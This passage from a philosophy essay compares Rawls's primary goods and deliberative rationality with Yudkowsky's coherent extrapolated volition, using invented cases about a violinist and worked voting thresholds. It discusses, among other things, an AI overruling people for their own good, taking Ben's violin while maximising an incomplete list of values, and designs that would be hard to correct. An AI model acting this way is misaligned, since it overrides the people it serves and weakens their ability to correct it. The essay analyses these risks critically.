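If Rawls meant in 1971 that everyone always wants more of each primary good, these studies refute his claim. But his parties need only the weaker claim that more is probably better for someone who does not yet know their plan of life. *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, a chapter published by Econlib, compares a plan of life to climbing a mountain and primary goods to climbing boots, which are valuable only as tools. On this view, the parties still have a reason to seek as much as possible for the worst off rather than just enough, because they don't know which mountain they will want to climb and a larger share is more likely to be enough. But this reason no longer applies once the share is enough for the most demanding plan they might have.

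The lottery study provides little evidence about the sums that matter to this argument. The incomes a trustee might compare, £20,000 and £30,000, are far below the point at which most people said they had enough. The study also could not have identified anyone like Ana, because the smallest prize was $10,000 and nobody could choose to receive no money.

It also doesn't show why people stopped where they did. Someone who chooses $10 million when $100 billion is just as likely may think the rest would be useless, or that it would ruin their life. If they think it useless, having more is still no worse for them, and the trustee's reasoning holds. But if they think it harmful, the reasoning fails for very large sums, and Schwartz is right about them.

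Other evidence raises doubts about income at ordinary levels. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* surveys people outside the global economic mainstream, many of them Indigenous, who have little monetary income. They frequently said they were very satisfied with their lives, and some communities scored about as high as the wealthiest countries. This suggests that some good ways of life need little money, but not that more money would harm these people. Lubag (2024), in *Economic inequality fuels desire for wealth and status, reveals global study*, reports research in which greater inequality increased people's desire for wealth and status. If that is right, the institutions the parties are choosing will partly determine how much money people want, and justifying those institutions by appealing to the wants they produce would be circular.

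Most of this evidence doesn't affect Rawls's later justification, because it appeals to what citizens need rather than what they want. In the 1982 essay he adds that people may have few final ends in common, and that those few may not be useful for a conception of justice. A person who would be content with $1 million in an ideal life still needs an income to leave a bad job or take up a new vocation, and surveys of how much people want cannot show otherwise.

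The evidence does bear on the division of responsibility, because Rawls says the division is plausible only if people can revise their ends in light of the means they expect. Wants that vary with age, culture and inequality are clearly not fixed, but people may not control these changes. If Ben came to want less from music after ten years without a decent violin, he would have adjusted to his income as Rawls expects, but perhaps without ever deciding to.

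## How a person's own ends would be extrapolated

Rawls takes his test for a rational plan of life from Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, and it resembles Yudkowsky's question about Fred. But Rawls does not let institutions apply the test, so a society run on his principles does not try to find out which plan Ben would choose with perfect foresight, even though that plan may be Ben's good.

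### Deliberative rationality

Rawls's principles of rational choice, such as preferring the plan that achieves everything a rival plan would and more, often fail to single out one plan. Suppose Ben must choose between a quartet that tours most of the year and one that plays near his home. Neither gives him everything the other does. In such cases, Rawls says, "we must finally choose for ourselves", by judging how much we want each thing.

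Rawls calls choosing a plan of life well "deliberative rationality". Sidgwick had described a person's good as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the results of every course open to them, and Rawls applies this to whole plans of life. The person knows the facts, makes no errors of reasoning and is not confused about what they really want. They imagine what it would be like to carry out each plan and choose the one that best serves their more fundamental desires. Rawls calls this the objectively rational plan, and it determines the person's real good. Someone who reasons well from incomplete information has only a subjectively rational plan, which may turn out badly through no fault of theirs.

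Reflection of this kind can change ends as well as means. A mathematician who wants to prove that π is an algebraic number will give up that aim on learning that π is not algebraic. Rawls adds that we can ask where our desires came from. An aversion may go back to a childhood accident, and a want may be unusually urgent because of earlier deprivation. (Sen worries more about the opposite case, in which deprivation makes people want less.) But a bad origin doesn't discredit a desire that fits well into a rational plan. If Ben first practised for hours to get away from a miserable home, he may still be right to go on playing.

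Rawls does not expect anyone to reflect this much in practice. He says we should deliberate only until further improvements to the plan are no longer worth the time and effort, and that a satisfactory plan is often enough. An AI that could do the deliberating with little time or effort would weaken this reason for stopping. But Rawls also leaves it to each person to judge how important their ends are, and such an AI would not obviously change that.

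Rawls can also accept a vague answer about which plan is best for a person more easily than Yudkowsky can. He admits that some arbitrariness remains, but he thinks the principles of right limit it enough that it makes no difference to justice. Ben has the same rights whichever quartet he ought to join, but anyone who proposes to act on his ideal plan has to know which plan that is.

### What a better-informed self would advise

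What is good for Ben can differ from what a fully informed Ben would want. In a LessWrong post, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for this person to look up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of them would not want to, because they would already know.

The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, what is good for Ben is what a fully and vividly informed Ben, who made no errors in reasoning, would want the actual Ben to want. The informed Ben may have no use for lessons himself, but he can still want the actual Ben to take them. Zhuang, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025), explains that Railton calls such things a person's objective interests, and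 that he thinks natural facts determine them whatever the person believes. Philosophers call theories like this full-information accounts of a person's good.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self cannot reasonably want the actual self to have a desire that would be irrational for the actual self. Suppose the informed Ben knows that the viola would suit him better, but for reasons the actual Ben cannot appreciate. It would be irrational for the actual Ben to give up the violin on a hunch, even a correct one. Shemmer concludes that an informed self can recommend only what it could justify with information it could reliably convey.

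### Four changes to Ben

Railton offers a definition, but Yudkowsky needs a procedure that an AI could run, which he calls a "dynamic". He warns that this label guarantees nothing, because it could also be applied to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

Yudkowsky proposes working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. To see how these changes would affect someone's ends, suppose Ben wants a place in a good quartet. He also wants a loud, bright violin that costs £40,000, because he thinks it will win him the place. He plans to practise alone for six hours a day, and he hopes his rival Tom will fail his next audition.

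Once Ben knows more, he no longer wants the violin, because he learns that a quieter one, at £12,000, would suit a quartet better. He still wants a place in the quartet, since the violin was only a means to it. This is the same kind of correction as telling Fred where the diamond is.

Thinking faster would also first change how a person pursues their ends. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. Ben might similarly realize that he would improve more by spending half of his six hours rehearsing with other people. But Yudkowsky also counts thinking with more neurons as "thinking faster", and greater intelligence could change what Ben enjoys. If Rawls's Aristotelian Principle is right, a much cleverer Ben might find Haydn's quartets as dull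 as a good chess player finds draughts.

Yudkowsky uses an example to explain what it means to become more the person one wishes to be. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred and that he invented the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years. If Fred hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

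For the same reason, the extrapolation would leave out Ben's hope that Tom will fail, if Ben thinks envy is petty and wishes he didn't feel it. But suppose envy also gets him out of bed to practise at six in the morning. Without it, he might be content to play with friends on Sundays. Yudkowsky would have the AI check whether a person wants a given desire included before working out their volition. Ben might want to keep the ambition and lose the envy, but that may be impossible.

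The last change adds the influence of other people. In real life people influence one another, and Yudkowsky thinks some of that influence makes them kinder, so he does not want to extrapolate the person Ben would become by making all his decisions in isolation. The extrapolation could leave out influences that people would judge not worth including, such as ever more appealing trash television. This change probably affects Ben's ends more than the other changes do. He loves quartets because his mother taught him the violin, and another thirty years in different company might lead him to jazz, to teaching or back to Haydn.

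### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he calls ad hoc, of what can go wrong when extrapolating a person's volition. One is spread, the extent to which the extrapolated volition is random, unpredictable or too hard to compute. If there is a 30 per cent chance you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has some spread. Ben's volition about what to do after thirty more years of other people's influence has a great deal of spread.

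Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you had one but would complain if you didn't. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, discusses a more serious example, in which you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. Ben may be in this position about touring, if he would long for home while on the road and for the road while at home. Better foresight doesn't help him, because he would only foresee that he will regret either choice. Rawls says that people who follow a rational plan do not wish they had done something else, so it is also unclear on his account whether Ben has a rational plan.

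Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, they would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. The quieter violin is a short distance from Ben's present wishes. Yudkowsky counts Fred's rejection of the murder as medium distance, although he thinks we would call it short if people routinely altered their own minds. A superintelligent Ben's reasons for finding Haydn dull are probably at a long distance.

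The wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread. Someone who cannot decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But if they are unsure what kind of person to become, that one uncertainty may affect thousands of other decisions. If Ben would clearly give up his envy, his hopes about Tom are settled, but how hard he would then want to work at the violin may become much less predictable.

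Ben's wish for a place in a good quartet is the original wish he is most likely to keep. He would still want the place with better information and after a week of clear thinking, and he might still want it without his envy. It is uncertain whether he would want it if he were much more intelligent or had spent decades in new company.

### Can one self compare whole lives?

Both Railton's adviser and Yudkowsky's procedure seem to need a version of Ben who can compare a life of touring with a life at home. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel doubted that anyone could do this. He argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. After twenty years of touring, Ben might never find out what a quiet life is like for someone who has always been content with one.

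The writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. If Ben lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how he experiences the later ones. So suppose he forgets each life before he begins the next, and recovers all his memories at the end. The Ben who remembers every life has a different outlook from the Bens who lived them, and he may misjudge what those lives were like. Sobel adds that the process could drive him mad. He might also decide, after far better lives, that the ordinary Ben is so limited that he would be better off dead.

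Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing liquorice ice cream over peach, which leaves your tastes as they were, with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness", which means choosing what sensibilities to have. Fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain sort of person. Rosati thought that an adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a personality of their own on which to base a preference.

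She also argued that people may have no reason to listen to such an adviser. A tactless man's adviser must empathize with the man's friends to understand how he hurts them. If the man himself lacks empathy, he may not care what someone so different wants for him, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order it to please an imaginary self who loves it. An informed Ben would have to know what silence means to Ana after thirty years in her order. If knowing this made him want silence too, the actual Ben could reasonably ask why that should matter to him.

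Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories in which the informed self knows everything, and that a self who knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing need not become someone else. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the related complaint that these theories identify people with their present motives and so cannot help them decide what kind of person to be. He argues that people's ideals are already among their motives, which supports Yudkowsky's treatment of envy. Ben already wishes he were less envious, so an adviser who takes that wish seriously is not imposing a stranger's values on him.

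*Against utilitarianism* argues that Sobel's argument assumes the judge must never make a mistake. If some error is acceptable, a judge with incomplete knowledge of each life can still be useful. In the discussion below the post, one reader judges a day with a good book better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons, without having had to live through both.

Crazy88 and Muehlhauser defend Yudkowsky in a similar way, arguing that a philosophical definition of a person's good has to give the right answer in every case, whereas Yudkowsky wants only a reasonably good method of estimating it. They suggest a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of Ben extrapolated from different moments in his life and along different paths, and let them vote and bargain. No single Ben would have to live every life or have his memories erased. But no member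 of the parliament would know all the lives it was comparing, and if most of the paths led to madness, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad.

Treating the answer as an estimate helps less than it seems to, because an estimate can be more or less accurate only if there is a fact to estimate. If no fact determines whether touring is better for Ben, a larger parliament will not give a more accurate answer, and a 51 per cent vote for touring may only reflect how the AI chose the members. It is then more honest to say, as another reader of Gwern's post does, that the two lives are incomparable.

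Yudkowsky answered some of Sobel's objections in the comments under crazy88's post. He attributed the verdict that Ben would be better off dead to loss aversion, a known bias. People typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, so a perfected Ben would see ordinary life as a terrible loss. Weighing losses this way already leads people to make inconsistent choices, and Yudkowsky thinks any extrapolation would have to replace such evaluations.

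He also denies that an informed self must adopt the desires of every life it considers. A version of him addicted to heroin would want heroin, but he does not want that craving to count as a reason to give him the drug. He would rather judge possible lives by his present values, including how much he now cares about his future selves getting what they want. He concedes that this restates Sobel's problem more than it solves it, because someone still has to specify how to predict a desire accurately without being moved by it.

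### The same facts in different words

Full information is also harder to define than the example of the diamond suggests. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. J. David Velleman objected in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988) that there are many ways to make the same facts vivid, and that they can affect our desires differently. Someone could describe Ben's year on tour as 140 concerts or as 140 hotel rooms. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first might make him want to go and the second to stay home. Giving him both does not solve the problem, because someone must still decide which comes first and how much detail each should have.

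The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this worry in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021). He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She might regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had shown her a better way to live. The rule that she should have all the facts does not settle which of these judgments to trust, or whether the fully informed version of her should have read the novel.

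The AI can limit the damage by checking which desires stay the same however it presents the facts. If Ben still wants to play quartets after hearing both descriptions of the tour and many others, his wish does not depend on the wording. If his wish to tour changes with the description, the AI can treat this as spread and refrain from choosing for him. We can then use Velleman's objection to identify which conclusions to distrust, although an AI can try only some of the possible descriptions and may miss one that would have changed Ben's mind.

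### Why correct anyone's ends?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why we should improve a person's desires at all before using them to determine what is good for him. We want a watch to have a charged battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and there would be no reason to charge the battery. Enoch thinks the same is true of desires. If what is good for Ben does not depend on his desires, it makes sense to improve his judgment so that he can discover it. But if his desires make things good for him, it is hard to see why improved desires should have more authority than the ones he has.

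The diamond example suggests a reply. When Fred asks for box A, he wants it as he believes it to be, and telling him the truth lets him respond to the box as it is. This gives someone who thinks value depends on desire a reason to correct factual mistakes, without relying on independent facts about value. The reply works well for Ben's violin, but it doesn't explain why the extrapolation should make him more intelligent or less envious. Those changes alter Ben, and he may not be mistaken about anything. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. Yudkowsky's four changes support this, because a good reason for the first is not automatically a reason for the rest.

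For the other changes, a defender can appeal to Ben's own wishes about how he should change, but Carlsmith doubts that this settles the matter. Ben may have conflicting wishes about what kind of person to become, just as he has conflicting wishes about touring. Even if he doesn't, it is unclear why a wish about his desires should always override the desires themselves. He may wish he cared less about music and more about money, and he could be wrong to want that. If we instead consult the wishes he would have after idealization, we must already have chosen an idealization. Requiring the resulting person to endorse the procedure would still allow many procedures, including one that made Ben care only about paperclips.

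Carlsmith also asks how far a person should trust a self that has changed a great deal. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with tiny mirrored machines that are not conscious. This idealized self can explain their value only by comparing it to happiness and to abstract jazz. The actual Carlsmith would prefer a world of puppies playing in the grass, but his idealized self calls this a dreadful mistake. By hypothesis, he would agree if he went through the same process, but that does not show that the process preserved what he cares about.

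Carlsmith thinks we should treat idealized selves as possible advisers. They may disagree about many things, but hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so their agreement can still show that some choices would be mistakes. He thinks each person has to decide how much to defer to them. On this view, Ben's reflection partly creates his ends, and an AI cannot discover in advance an answer that depends on a choice he has not made.

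### Stopping early

These objections are much weaker against short extrapolations. Ben would prefer the quieter violin as soon as he heard the four instruments together, without becoming vastly more intelligent. Yudkowsky recommends that people helping a friend keep to short extrapolations that the friend would readily accept, because he thinks we are too bad at predicting others and too fond of interfering for their own good. On this view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer.

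Yudkowsky does not apply the same limit to an AI. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a dangerous wish and then granted it anyway would not have helped Fred. Whether a machine may overrule someone for their own good is a separate question. He also wants extrapolation to go far enough to detect moral mistakes. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and he expects some of our own practices would horrify us if we understood them better. An AI that extrapolated only as far as we would readily agree to could miss them.

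Yudkowsky's compromise is to make prohibitions easier than positive commands. If there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, he thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Likewise, if a distant future Ben would love the viola for reasons we cannot understand, no one should take away the present Ben's violin, though it might be reasonable to keep a viola in the house. Yudkowsky soon had doubts about putting such rules in the AI's initial design. He kept the passage but added that they might suit a later stage better, since they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct.

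A longer extrapolation could also proceed in small steps, with Ben approving each one before the next. This prevents a sudden jump to a self he would not recognize. But a hundred steps that each seem reasonable can still change him a great deal, and a different order might change him in a different way, as Carlsmith's worry about the novel suggests. So even if Ben approves every step, he might not approve of the overall change if he could see it from the beginning.

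When extrapolation gives widely differing results, Yudkowsky says that an AI in its early stages should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess. The LessWrong reference page quotes his later remark that an AI facing several possible outcomes should keep acceptable ways forward open and "not try to decide itself". This matches Rawls's principle of keeping options open.

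Leaving the question open works well when the spread comes from facts Ben has yet to learn. It helps less with muddle, because waiting will not stop him from wanting whichever life he does not have. Some options also expire. If the touring quartet needs an answer by Friday and he waits longer, someone else gets the place. An AI could tell Ben what touring is like and warn him that he will probably complain whatever he does, but he would still have to decide by Friday how much he wants to go.

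## Whether extrapolation would itself yield general conditions of life

An AI could be unable to work out whether Ben should join the touring quartet and still be confident that he would rather not die of a curable disease. Ana and Chloe would presumably agree about the disease and have no view on the quartet. So an AI that acts only on what people's extrapolated wishes have in common might end up providing conditions that suit almost any way of life, much as Rawls's institutions do. Yudkowsky expected something like this in 2004 but decided not to build it into the design.

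### Background rules and first aid

Yudkowsky guessed that people would not want an AI to run their lives. He thought they would want it to apply "emergency first aid" to human civilization and then leave them to decide their own futures, giving humanity a breathing space in which to grow up. The AI would choose a small set of background rules without arranging the details of anyone's life. These rules would be regularities in how the world behaves, like laws of nature, not laws that officials enforce. One rule of the present world is that people age, grow weaker and sicker, and die, which he thought was the opposite of what he would prefer. The new rules should be few enough to learn in a reasonable time and clear enough for people to use.

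He gave a fuller reason for preferring rules in a later essay, *Free to Optimize*. In his example, an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000, predicts that you will earn $999,750, and gives you $250. Your work makes no difference to the total, even though you earn nearly all of it, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would earn nothing. A second AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, so you end up with $1,999,750. It gives you far more but interferes less, because every dollar you earn adds to your total. The flat million is an all-purpose means, and it leaves more up to you than a top-up based on a forecast of your life.

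Yudkowsky also had a technical reason to expect general results. Most details of one person's wishes would have little effect on the outcome, because they would be too hard to predict or other people would not share them. Predicting a whole population might be easier. An AI might be 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing to some proposal, without knowing how any one of them would decide. He guessed that people's wishes would be more likely to converge where the need was more obvious. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of an AI that finds people agree about not being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, and so should protect them from the paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings.

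### Why a yes is harder than a no

Yudkowsky calls people's extrapolated wishes coherent when many of them strongly agree, with little muddle or spread, and no strong disagreement counters them. So a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. In his design, the AI would need relatively little agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures, but a great deal to steer humanity into one. A "yes" would also lose weight faster than a "no" as the extrapolation grew longer.

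He gave no numbers, but invented ones can show how this might work. Suppose an AI has extrapolated the wishes of Ana, Ben and Chloe about four measures. It scores each wish from −5 (strongest opposition) to +5 (strongest support), and acts on a measure only if the scores total at least 6 and none is −3 or lower.

| Measure | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Does the AI act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
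| Curing disease | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | Yes |
| Compulsory contemplation | 5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | No |
| Concert halls | −1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Step-free streets | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | Yes |

The AI cures disease and removes the steps. Compulsory contemplation fails both tests. The concert halls fail because only Ben wants them, although nobody minds them much. The AI has more or less preferred all-purpose means to thick ends, without being told to.

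The AI is more cautious when a score comes from a distant future self, one whose reasons we could not understand. Suppose it counts only a tenth of a positive score from such a self, but four fifths of a negative one. If all three distant selves gave a measure 5, the total would be only 1.5 and the AI would not act. If just one of them gave it −5, this would count as −4 and block the measure.

The result is general only because the three people differ. If Ben and Chloe were replaced by two nuns from Ana's convent who each gave compulsory contemplation a 4, the total would be 13, nobody would object, and the AI would impose a thick end on everyone. Extrapolation might make people more alike, since Yudkowsky's procedure includes the influence they would have on one another if they had "grown up farther together". If they all came to share Ana's religion, the AI would no longer have a reason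 to stay out of religious matters.

If any one of billions of people could block a measure, almost nothing would pass, so the AI would need a more lenient rule. In a town of 100, it might act if the average score is at least 2 (equivalent to a total of 6 among three people) and fewer than ten people score −3 or lower. If 95 residents score like Ana and five like Ben, compulsory contemplation averages 4.55 and goes ahead despite the five who hate it, because it would take ten to block it.

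The same rule can also reject a general condition of life. If Chloe is the only wheelchair user among the 100 and everyone else gives step-free streets a 1, the average is 1.04 and the steps stay. Nobody opposes removing them, but too few people want it strongly enough. Someone who did not know whether they would turn out to be Chloe would have more reason to choose ramps. A defender of extrapolation can reply that the other 99 would give higher scores if they understood how steps affect Chloe's daily life. Perhaps they would, but whether she gets ramps would then depend on how much her neighbours would come to care.

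The totals also assume that a 5 from Ana expresses as strong a wish as a 5 from Chloe. Yudkowsky wants the strength of people's wishes to count, but he gives no common scale for measuring it. Rawls compared shares of primary goods partly to avoid needing such a scale.

### The rules Yudkowsky took back

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the background rules within two days of writing about them. He decided that they described a nice place to live, and that he had mistaken this description for a starting point for finding out what people want. The rules were guesses, and including them would make the AI more complicated and more likely to contain mistakes. An AI good enough to rely on should be able to work out such rules for itself, and if the programmers put them in at the beginning, people might find them hard to remove.

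His doubts about making a "no" easier than a "yes" came from the same change of mind. If every change requires a compromise, so does abolishing that requirement. He therefore wanted people to be able to rewrite the whole procedure if they agreed strongly enough.

This matters for the comparison with Rawls because the thresholds kept the example's results so general. Once the thresholds are only guesses, the claim that extrapolation would yield general conditions of life is a prediction about what people would want. Rawls's parties ask for all-purpose means because they know nothing more specific about themselves, and they would do so even if everyone in their society belonged to Ana's order. Extrapolation would reveal that everyone belonged to it, and its results might reflect that.

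### Why not write the list down?

If the answer is probably going to be health, safety and freedom, it may seem simpler to program these in directly. Yudkowsky's main objection is that any such list would leave too much out. He imagines everything that a person values as a sum of components:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is a way the world could go, and each component measures how well it does by one human drive or concern. Programmers who list ten values give the AI rough copies of the first ten components, V₁ to V₁₀, and leave out the other 235. An AI that maximizes the sum of the ten copies will give up any amount of a missing component for a tiny gain in one that it has. If the list includes health but not music, and practising the violin for six hours a day slightly raises Ben's risk of injuring his wrist, the AI will take his violin away. Yudkowsky's own example is the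 science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from harm and distress but disregard their liberty.

A longer list may not help. Arbital mentions one by the philosopher William Frankena that begins with life, consciousness and activity and continues through health, pleasure and happiness to about 25 more items. It is surely still incomplete. People also revise their lists. The ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle. Someone who programmed in "liberal democratic values" today would probably want to adjust the definition after more discussion, and should not want to be stuck with the first version a million years later.

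These are good arguments against a list of ends but weaker ones against a list of means. Rawls leaves music off his list on purpose, because Ben is supposed to supply that part himself. If an AI protected Ben's liberties, made sure he had an income and then stopped, he could keep playing the violin even if nobody had thought to protect that. But the AI would have to stop, because one that kept increasing his income without limit might treat his playing as an obstacle.

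Someone must also get the list of means right. Yudkowsky guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong. If each right independently has a 70 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 per cent. With five rights it rises to about 17 per cent, but a list of five probably omits more that matters. Courts can reinterpret a mistaken right and legislatures can amend it, so mistakes in a constitution are easier to tolerate than mistakes in an AI that nobody can correct.

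### When the majority is cruel

Refusing to write anything down also carries a risk, which Yudkowsky describes. Perhaps only 20 per cent of people are kind, or would become so on reflection. The other 80 per cent might then agree to disenfranchise them, or to make them grow up selfish. They might also let anyone with a computer do whatever they like on it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. This would not harm anyone who voted on it, so only people who care about fairness would object. Yudkowsky says CEV as he understood it could lead to these outcomes.

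Rawls excludes such results at the outset. In *A Theory of Justice* he says that interests whose satisfaction would violate justice have no value, so there is nothing to weigh against the victims' claims. A utilitarian, he says, must instead count the pleasure people take in discriminating against others before concluding that the harm outweighs it. The parties in Rawls's original position secure equal liberties without knowing whether anyone wants to oppress others, and those liberties then limit the ends that people may pursue. If 80 per cent of citizens turn out to be cruel, they may well overturn a just constitution, but under Rawls's theory they are not entitled to do so.

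Yudkowsky was hopeful that cruelty would not win. He argued that the wishes of people who hate one another cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Hateful wishes do cancel out when two groups hate each other equally, but not when everyone else hates a small group, because the majority's wishes then add up.

Christian Rovner, a correspondent, told Yudkowsky that he was uncomfortable with a design that did not rule such outcomes out. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, so programmers who wrote in a bill of rights would be imposing their own beliefs on everyone else. He asked what he would say to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid mistakes. He would advise them not to write in their own moral principles. They would give him the same advice, so he concluded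 that he should follow it. He added that before reading anyone's advice, he would delete that person's name from it, so that nobody could recommend handing the world to themselves.

Deleting the name is a very weak version of Rawls's veil, which would also hide the advisers' religion from them. The programmers from al-Qaeda object to a right to leave Islam because they know they are Muslims. If they did not know which faith they held, they would have a strong reason to want everyone to be free to practise their religion and to leave it. Rawls can therefore defend some rights without relying only on the programmers' beliefs, but his defence assumes that people should set their religion aside when they choose basic rules. Someone who rejects that assumption will still see the bill of rights as an imposition. Yudkowsky's worry about drafting mistakes also remains, because the veil shows why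 people need freedom of religion but not how to define it for a machine.

CEV has one protection against a cruel majority. Yudkowsky allows for a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who could look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and answer only yes or no. The programmers may switch the AI off but not steer it toward a result they prefer. However, a good future would also shock the judge. Yudkowsky imagines how America in 2000 would look to someone from 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. He thinks something about the distant future is bound to horrify us however well things go. If so, the judge's horror will often be poor evidence that anything is wrong. And if our moral beliefs are too unreliable for us to write down ten rights, it is hard to see why one person's reaction should be reliable enough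 for the final decision.

Yudkowsky expected people's extrapolated wishes to eventually produce a bill of rights, and perhaps to make it permanently binding. He wanted it to come from humanity rather than from him.

A minority might instead protect itself by objecting strongly. Arbital suggests that people who care about animals don't need to seize control of the AI to protect them, since few others would gain much from hurting animals and a small group with strong feelings should be decisive. But a rule that gives weight to strong objections also gives weight to people with cruel ends. Thomas Cederborg pointed this out about a version of Bostrom's parliament in which members represent different people and, if they cannot agree, a randomly chosen member decides everything. Suppose one member in 100 sincerely wants to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to them, while the other 99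 would all create the same heaven, worth +1. If talks break down, the expected value for the 99 is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. The cruel member can therefore demand everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this was reason enough not to use such a parliament.

A different fallback, such as leaving everyone as they were, would remove the threat. But it would do so by not letting anyone gain from a desire to harm others, which is much the same as Rawls's exclusion. Anyone designing a procedure for combining wishes apparently has to decide whether cruel wishes count, since including every wish means including the cruel ones.

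### Conditions first, ends later

Another possibility is to establish good conditions now and let people work out later what to do with them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined an AI that would act as the operating system, or "Sysop", of the whole Solar System. Everyone then alive could have their mind transferred to a computer and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or stay on Earth. People could do as they liked with their share unless they tried to use it against someone else. If Ben tried to turn his into a laser aimed at Chloe's house, the Sysop would stop him with something like a computer's "illegal operation" message. Yudkowsky wanted a single system because, if independent communities had perfect defences, nobody outside could intervene if their rulers were torturing the inhabitants.

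This is close to equal liberties combined with an equal share of wealth, and it rules out the cruelty that CEV leaves possible. But even in 2001 Yudkowsky did not treat it as a basic moral principle. He thought the AI should set it up only if the AI predicted good results. By 2004 he had a further objection to starting with a separate sphere for each person. If people decide together first, they can still choose to give everyone their own sphere later, but people who each control only their own sphere cannot redesign how the spheres interact.

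Yudkowsky gives the example of infants. A six-month-old's mind probably contains no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might turn it into something its parents would not recognize as a person. He was not sure this would be wrong, but he did not want to settle the matter by accident. Letting everyone choose for themselves already assumes an answer about who is ready to choose.

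The Sysop would also favour some ways of life. Ben, for example, could own part of a moon and still have nobody to play quartets with. Yudkowsky suggests in a footnote that anyone who creates a new person might have to give them enough resources to live on, since otherwise people could copy themselves until everyone was poor. The rule is sensible, but a couple whose religion values large families would have to divide their share among many children, while a hermit could keep all of his.

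More recent proposals concern whole societies. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best kind of society would be. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to superintelligence, MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a more general aim. He calls this aim viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares pursuing it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go. In a version of the essay with notes and readers' comments, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose future has an expected value at least half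 that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

MacAskill borrows directly from Rawls to describe such a society. He proposes "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its members aim for. He suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society steer, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging debate so that better arguments win. He calls the list provisional.

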